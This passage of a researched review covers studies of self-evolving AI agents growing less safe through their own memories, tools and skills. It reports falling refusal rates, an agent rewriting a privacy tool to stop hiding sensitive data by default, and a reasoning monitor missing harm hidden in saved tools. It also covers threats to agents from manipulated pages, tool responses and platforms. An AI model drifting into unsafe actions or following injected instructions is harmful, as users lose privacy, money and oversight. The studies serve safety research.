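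The workflow test used only one model. When the researchers gave the same model AgentNet's memory instead, its refusal rate on the same requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. Before any evolution, the model refused 36.3% of requests in the workflow test and 46.3% in the memory test, so the experimental set-up alone can make a considerable difference, but both drops are much larger than this ten-point gap.

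### How far the fixes went

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each component.

| Test | Fix | Before evolution | After evolution | With the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-trained 7B model, safe rate | Further training on 1,000 safety examples | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Coding agent's memory, refusal rate | Memories labelled "for reference only" | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
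| Hand-written memories, unsafe rate | The same label | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Outside code, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate | Instruction to check safety and refuse if unsafe | not applicable | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow, refusal rate | Safety reminder in the selection step | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory label didn't hurt performance on the 50 software problems, where the agent still solved 60%, but it reversed only 12.5 points of the 45-point drop in refusals. The safety prompt for outside code worked much better, which suggests that the original instructions caused many of the failures, but the model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious repositories. The paper doesn't report how often the prompt made models reject clean repositories.

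For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before saving it and having a model check it again before reuse. They didn't test this. They also recommend isolating the agent's code from other systems, logging every self-modification, keeping a safe version to return to, and requiring human approval for important actions.

### Tests by other researchers

Misevolution now has its own benchmarks and a survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory itself did some of the follow-up work, including new memory and tool tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Independent studies have addressed several weaknesses of the original experiments.

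*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary experience can make an agent less safe. The team is mostly at Harbin Institute of Technology and doesn't include Weinan Zhang. They let agents gather experience only from harmless web or household tasks, without changing the underlying models, and then gave them harmful tasks. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. On a test of web agents, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

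Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a longer prompt alone would have the same effect, which Shao and colleagues had not done for their coding agent. In a second version of the web test, real experience raised GPT-4o's attack success rate from 37% to 51%, while extra instructions of the same length raised it only to 38%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the content of the memories matters, because they describe how to carry out tasks but rarely when to refuse. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe.

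Greater capability also explains some of the harm here. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where an agent went from safe to unsafe, the experience mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it would otherwise have failed.

Adding memories of refusals limited the damage, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks. Any system that learns from its own history faces this problem, because it needs examples of both acting and refusing and has to recognise which apply.

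*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for unsafe memories, supports the link from the other direction. Removing the memory substantially lowered the attack success rate.

The most informative test of newer models is *SEABench*, by Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026). They criticise the misevolution study for comparing overall safety before and after evolution without showing that evolution caused particular failures. They pair each evolving agent with one that doesn't evolve. Both act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

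The evolving agents completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the non-evolving agents. They also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the non-evolving agents never did. One agent took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and revised it to hide them only on request.

Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the evolving agent would fail and its non-evolving partner would not, so the contrast of 43.9% with zero does not estimate everyday risk. Counting every task version tried during the search gives a fairer comparison, though the search still shaped those versions. The evolving agents failed in 32% of these attempts and the non-evolving agents in 24%. The problem persists in 2026 models, with failure rates in the final tests ranging from 30% for GPT 5.6 Luna to 61% for Kimi K2.5.

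Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It performed worst when the flaw was inside a saved tool, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures as reusable "skills". They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm during harmless tasks in a new session. But nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were deliberately malicious, so the study is better evidence of how bad experience persists than of how it arises.

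Their remedy resembles the check Shao and colleagues had proposed for tools. It inspects a skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In tests on one of the agents, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The check sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed, so the agent completed fewer tasks. A modified version kept task completion within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's and still cut harm by 16 points.

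## Trust, conflict and governance among agents: the group's papers and Zhang's statements

The misevolution study recommended that humans approve an agent's important actions. The agent then has to recognise which actions are important, because an agent that asked about every tap would save its user no work. Zhang has co-authored a paper on this problem and several on what happens when agents deal with other agents, companies and platforms they have no particular reason to trust.

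### VeriOS: an agent that stops to ask

In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a GUI agent to question its user when conditions look untrustworthy. First author Zheng Wu did the work as an intern at OPPO, which had also worked on Hammer. Weinan Zhang is eighth of the eleven authors. The corresponding authors are Zhaoxiang Wang of OPPO and Zhuosheng Zhang, another researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

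Before each action, the agent reads the user's instruction and a screenshot, and assigns the situation to one of five classes:

- **Normal:** nothing stands in the way of the task.
- **Environmental anomaly:** a pop-up, a lost connection or a crash.
- **Sensitive action:** for example, a tap that might give an app access to the user's location.
- **Missing information:** the instruction is too vague to carry out.
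- **Multiple choices:** several options would fit the instruction.

The agent acts in a normal situation and has to ask the user in the other four. After the user answers, it looks at the same screen again, together with its question and the answer, and must then act, so it can't keep asking. Some earlier agents attached a confidence score to each action and handed the task to the user when the score was too low. The user then had to work out what was wrong and operate the device.

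Existing models did both parts of this job poorly. Popular agents assigned only 47% to 61% of screenshots to the right class. Adding correct questions and answers to the prompt made three of four models worse in normal situations. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text, fell from 37.8% to 30.5%.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and turned each labelled example into two training tasks. In the first, the model receives the instruction and the screenshot and must produce the class and a suitable question. In the second, it also receives the question and answer and must produce the class and the right action. The two tasks for each example came back to back. The smaller model scored 57.2% overall with this order, compared with 41.2% when the tasks came in random order.

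Reinforcement learning followed. The model produced several outputs for the same input, and the training favoured those with above-average rewards. The reward was

R = ½(r_scenario + r_action).

Here r_scenario is 1 if the class and the question are both right, and 0 otherwise. r_action is the average of two scores of 0 or 1, one for the type of action and one for its exact details. An output with the right class, question and type of action but the wrong spot on the screen would earn ½(1 + ½) = 0.75.

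### What the VeriOS tests found

The researchers collected 622 screenshots from phones, desktop computers, websites and tablets. Their reported percentages correspond to a test set of 187, split as the table shows. The figures are the share of correct actions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is the strongest of the 13 comparison models.

| Situation | Test screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VeriOS (32B) before reinforcement learning | VeriOS (32B) after |
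| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choices | 42 | 16.7% | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 14 | 21.4% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| Environmental anomaly | 22 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 77.8% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 82 | 72.0% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Total as reported | 187 | 54.0% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

The last total is not comparable with the other two because it is the simple average of the five rows above it, while the others count every screenshot equally. Calculated the same way as the others, it would be about 70.4%. VeriOS therefore leads the strongest comparison model by about 16 points, not the 20 that the paper reports, and reinforcement learning added between one and two points.

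That is still a substantial lead, and it comes entirely from the untrustworthy situations. Part of it reflects the extra information VeriOS gets by asking the user. The comparison models seem to have received no answers from the user, since their scores in normal situations are identical to those from the earlier runs without questions and answers. A model that can't ask is unlikely to succeed when the instruction omits something essential. The results support asking, but they don't show how much better VeriOS uses an answer than another model would.

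It is also unclear how often the agent asks at the wrong time. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller version classified 80% of the screenshots correctly and the larger one 75%, but these figures don't separate needless questions from missed ones. The difference matters because a missed question can give away the user's location, while a needless one wastes a few seconds, though a user who gets many may start approving things without reading. The tests also used single screenshots and answers written in advance, so they don't show how the agent would perform on a whole task with a real person.

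### Common rules for agents

Asking the user is a natural safeguard when one agent serves one person. It works less well when agents with different owners pass work to each other, because users don't read most of the messages. Those agents need a protocol, a shared set of rules and formats for identifying themselves, making requests and replying.

*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), with Zhang as last author, distinguishes protocols that connect an agent to tools and data, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from those that connect agents to each other, such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Gaowei Chang, a co-author, comes from the ANP community.

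The survey compares the designs using a five-day trip from Beijing to New York. With MCP, one travel agent calls the flight, hotel and weather services itself. With A2A, the flight agent can get the forecast directly from the weather agent. With ANP, the airline, hotel and weather site each have their own agent, which sends formal requests across company boundaries. The flexibility of A2A and ANP makes accountability harder. The MCP travel agent handles every exchange, so its log covers the whole job, but with A2A or ANP an investigator might have to combine records from several agents or companies.

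Yang and colleagues suggest judging a protocol's security by the number of ways it can verify an agent's identity, how narrowly it can set permissions (such as to a single data field), and whether it removes sensitive details before passing information on. They don't score the protocols on these criteria, although they promise a comparative analysis in the abstract. They explain that such comparisons quickly become outdated. MCP, for instance, had no authentication when Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 but had it by early 2025.

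Their proposals for later protocols include sharing summaries or anonymised results instead of raw data, with access depending on an agent's role and task. They also envisage layered protocols, in which lower layers carry messages and higher ones could contain ethical, legal and social constraints. They don't explain who would write these constraints or how anyone would enforce them.

Some of the survey's other ideas would make privacy and oversight harder. An "agent mesh", modelled on a group chat, would let every member read the group's whole message history, which conflicts with minimizing disclosure. An "agent data network" would let agents exchange memory snapshots and other machine-readable data "without requiring human intervention or visibility". That might be efficient, but it would be hard for people to audit.

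*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes communication standards for agents, such as A2A and MCP, as an area of current research. It also explains that common standards wouldn't be enough, because an error can spread from one agent to the next even when messages follow a standard format, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

### Threats on the "agentic web"

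*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an internet on which agents plan, negotiate and buy things for their users. Zhang is one of its eighteen authors and one of the three corresponding authors. The paper lists sixteen threats to an agent's reasoning, communication or use of money.

- **Reasoning:** An agent looking for a cheap flight keeps meeting pages that emphasise comfort, and gradually shifts to premium seats.
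- **Communication:** A hotel adds a false "VIP status" to the information that an agent carries between services, and the agent then buys unnecessary upgrades elsewhere.
- **Money:** An agent books non-refundable business-class tickets for a family on a tight budget.

These threats can combine. An agent whose goal has drifted may be easier to exploit through a protocol, and may end up making an unauthorised purchase. The damage can persist in the agent's memory. One listed threat is a shopping agent that learns from manipulated feedback to prefer sponsored results. This agent resembles the refund agent in the misevolution study.

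*Agentic Web* recommends "zero trust" as the main defence. An agent would check every tool's response, as well as the user's request, against a security policy, because a compromised tool can return instructions for a further harmful action. The paper also discusses giving agents only the permissions that a task requires, using other models to search for weaknesses before release, and adding guardrails that check actions as the agent works.

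They acknowledge that an agent has to rely on its tools to be useful, but to be secure it has to assume that any of them may be compromised. How much an agent can distrust its tools and still get work done remains an open question.

The paper is less specific about governance. It calls for human oversight, especially of high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for ways to judge another agent's reliability. It counts payments among the riskiest uses of agents, but leaves open which technical safeguards and regulations they need. Bengio and colleagues point out that liability for harm is hard to assign when nobody can establish when or how a group of agents failed.

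Researchers have demonstrated some of the sixteen threats, including attacks through MCP, but most of the examples in *Agentic Web* are hypothetical. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that methods for estimating the likelihood and harm of such chains of failures remain underdeveloped. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but not for estimating how often the threats occur.

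*BetaWeb* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), with Zhang as last and corresponding author, proposes establishing trust among agents through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single party can easily alter. The blockchain would record agents' identities, tasks and reputations, and pay them automatically. Nearly every step should run on it to keep the need for trust low. The main difficulty is doing this at scale without slowing the system down, which the paper acknowledges is an unsolved problem. It leaves a prototype to future work.

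Even a fast blockchain would prove only that an agent had submitted a result, not that the result was right. *Agentic Web* gives the example of a research agent with a high reputation that adds invented citations to a joint analysis. A permanent record would help people trace the citations to the agent afterwards, but its reputation would have helped it cause the harm.

### Why platforms might act against agents

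*Agentic Web* also predicts trouble for advertising, because an agent that reads a page for its user doesn't look at the adverts. In *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider how companies that depend on advertising will respond. Zhang is the last author and one of two corresponding authors. dblp lists the May 2025 version as *Superplatforms Have to Attack AI Agents*.

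They use "superplatform" to mean the main gateway to a wide range of other people's information or services, such as Google for web search or Amazon for shopping.

1. A superplatform decides what its users see and sells the best positions to advertisers. It also records what users do, which helps it to target adverts.
2. An agent goes straight to what its user wants. The platform shows fewer adverts and learns less about the user, while the agent's maker learns more.
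3. If people begin most tasks by asking an agent, its maker becomes the new gatekeeper. Advertisers could then pay that company instead.
4. A platform can build its own agent, but this solves only part of the problem. Amazon's agent can shop and Uber's can book a ride, but neither can arrange a whole trip across competing services.
5. A platform can also charge for its API, the software interface through which other programs reach its services. This doesn't stop a GUI agent, which a platform can't easily distinguish from a human user.
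6. The platform may therefore conclude that its last effective defence is to interfere with GUI agents.

Lin and colleagues use existing research on attacks against AI systems to consider what such interference would involve. A platform doesn't know how another company's agent works or what its user has asked for. Any interference would have to affect many different agents without disturbing human customers. They expect these requirements to conflict, since a change too subtle for people to notice may also be too weak to affect every agent. If such a change did work, asking the user, as VeriOS does, might not help much, because the user couldn't see the change either.

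They state that their position "is not an endorsement of such actions" and present it as a forecast that deserves early attention. They hope to encourage cooperation between platforms and agents.

### Objections and evidence

Lin and colleagues discuss two alternative views. One is that superplatforms have nothing to fear from agents, because they own years of data on searches and purchases and a new agent starts with almost none. Lin and colleagues reply that this advantage will shrink as more people use services through agents, because the agents' makers will collect data on behaviour across many services, while each platform will receive only what the agent passes on.

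The other view is that the two sides need each other. An agent could find a product and send the buyer to the platform's checkout, and the companies could share the revenue. Lin and colleagues agree that this could benefit both, but expect them to keep competing over who ranks the products and who owns the relationship with the customer. In the revised paper, which cites sources as recent as July 2026, they call disruption "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one". That is more cautious and more plausible than the title, because their argument shows that platforms have a motive, but platforms may still find a deal more profitable.

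The evidence that agents are already displacing platforms is thin. Lin and colleagues point out that Google's share of the search market has fallen below 90% for the first time since 2015. But that figure compares Google with other search engines, so it could have fallen because people switched to one of those, and it doesn't measure how many people now ask agents instead of searching.

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, filed in federal court in California in November 2025, fits the forecast better. Amazon accused Perplexity, an AI company, of disguising the shopping agent in its Comet browser as an ordinary human visitor. Lin and colleagues expected this kind of agent to cause the most conflict, and the alleged disguise shows why paid access alone may not prevent that conflict. But Amazon went to court openly, which is not among the three responses they assess (building an agent, restricting the API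 and disrupting other companies' agents). The case therefore supports their prediction of conflict but not of hidden interference. A platform that can win in court or negotiate a contract has less reason to risk its reputation on secret measures.

The paper's governance proposals don't assume that either side represents the user. An agent's maker could steer people towards companies that pay it a commission, much as the recommenders in Zhang's earlier work steered clicks. Lin and colleagues therefore want agents to disclose how they choose between services, let users adjust the ranking and keep logs that users can inspect. They accept that platforms may restrict agents to protect passwords or prevent spam, but argue that a hidden measure would be hard to justify as security if it hampers rival agents and spares the platform's own. They also want users to be able to switch agents without losing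 their data and preferences.

These tests would help a regulator distinguish protection from exclusion, but some cases would remain difficult. Lin and colleagues write that a user's permission doesn't give an agent an unlimited right to enter a platform. They also accept that platforms need some payment for access but don't say how much would be fair, and a high enough fee could exclude a rival as effectively as a technical barrier.

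### Zhang's own statements

The papers discussed here are joint work. None contains a separate statement by Zhang on agent risk, alignment or regulation, so they don't show his personal views on them.
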